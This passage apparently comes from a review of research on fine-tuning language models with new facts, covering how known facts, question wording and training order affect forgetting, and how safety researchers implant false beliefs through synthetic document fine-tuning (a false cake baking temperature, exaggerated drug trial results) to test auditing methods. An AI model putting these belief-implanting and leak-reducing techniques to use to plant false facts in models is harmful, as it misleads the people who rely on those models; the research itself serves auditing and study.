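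Including known facts with the same relations in the training data doesn't give full protection. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with real facts, such facts made up half of the training data, and accuracy still fell by 15 points. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned nearly all the new facts, whereas Dang and colleagues usually stopped after three passes. Accuracy also fell more on facts that the model had known less reliably, as we would expect if their true answers had smaller leads over the alternatives.

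The wording of a question also affects how much accuracy falls. Dang and colleagues taught the model new facts through one type of reasoning question, then tested it on variants. Accuracy fell by 18.8 per cent on variants with similar words and the same meaning, by 16.6 per cent on those with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 per cent on those with different words but the same meaning. The known facts in the mix should therefore probably share the edit's wording as well as its relation.

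One reason may be that the fine-tuned model gave less attention to people's names and more to the rest of the question. This is the opposite of the attention drift that ROME causes. When the researchers penalised changes in the attention outputs, the model forgot much less about the attribute that the new facts covered.

The order of training also mattered. When known facts made up 20 per cent of the data and came last, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well. Putting known facts last improved accuracy even on an attribute they didn't cover, so part of their benefit must be general, perhaps because they restore attention to names.

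### False facts implanted through synthetic documents

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe a false statement, for example to test whether an auditing method can discover it. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they train the model on thousands of generated articles, reports and other texts that treat the statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents per fact to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, including that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. After this training, the model used the new facts in related tasks far more consistently than after editing with AlphaEdit.

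The researchers also checked whether the model brought up the implanted topic in answers to unrelated or more general questions. One set of training documents exaggerated the trial results of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked a general question about how the US drug regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model mentioned Relyvrio and its supposed success. Adding an equal amount of ordinary web text to the training data reduced these mentions. So did starting each document with a fixed tag that the model wasn't trained to predict, which teaches it to associate the topic with the tag. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the topic somewhat more often than before training.

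This test counts any mention of the topic, true or false, so it doesn't show whether the model's other facts changed. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines this more directly, using a linear probe to estimate how strongly Llama 3 models represent statements as true before and after training on three false facts. For obviously true statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, the 8B model's average score fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue didn't lower the score, but training on mathematics lowered it to 0.80, so some of the drop may come from training on an unfamiliar type of text. A lower score also doesn't mean that the model would give a wrong answer.

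Those statements had nothing to do with the implanted facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones. However, this tested attitudes rather than facts about similar subjects.

Nobody seems to have tested the most closely related subjects, for example by asking a model trained to say that cakes bake at 450 °F about the right temperature for bread or biscuits. The results from Dang and colleagues give some reason to expect errors on such questions. Thousands of training documents repeat the new cake temperature, and the web text mixed in with them is unlikely to contain many correct baking temperatures.
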